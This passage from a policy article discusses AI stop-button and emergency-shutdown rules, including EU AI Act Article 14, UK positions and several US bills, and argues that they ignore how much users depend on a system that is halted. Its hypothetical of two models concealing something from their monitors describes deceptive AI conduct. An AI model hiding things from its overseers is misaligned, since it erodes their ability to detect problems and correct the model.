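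The European Union has already passed a stop-button requirement, but it isn't yet in force. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. It does not give officials the power to order a shutdown. The National Law Review reported that an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

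Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. Less than a month earlier, the government's own cybersecurity agency had urged organisations to make sure they could shut down their agents. The two positions are compatible, because a business can stop an agent on its own network, while a British minister has much less control over a model that runs in the United States.

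### What the proposals leave out

Lieu's bill does not mention what a company learns from its users or how people benefit from a system while it runs. Accounts of Kennedy's bill and the FRONTIER Act do not describe any duty to weigh these things either. Article 14 comes slightly closer by requiring a halt in a safe state, which recognises that stopping can be dangerous. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and Lieu's bill would require the secretary to consider the same risk when writing the rule.

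For interaction data the omission matters little, since a short suspension would cost a company only some new reactions.

The omission matters more for users. Suppose two models conceal something from their monitors, one that writes advertisements and one that schedules operations in 500 hospitals. An order under Lieu's bill must be proportionate to the incident, and the incidents are alike, so the secretary could give both companies the same order. Nothing in the emergency provisions would require the secretary to ask how many operations the hospitals would have to cancel. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence. The secretary would then need to know who depends on each model, and the companies would have to collect that information before an emergency.
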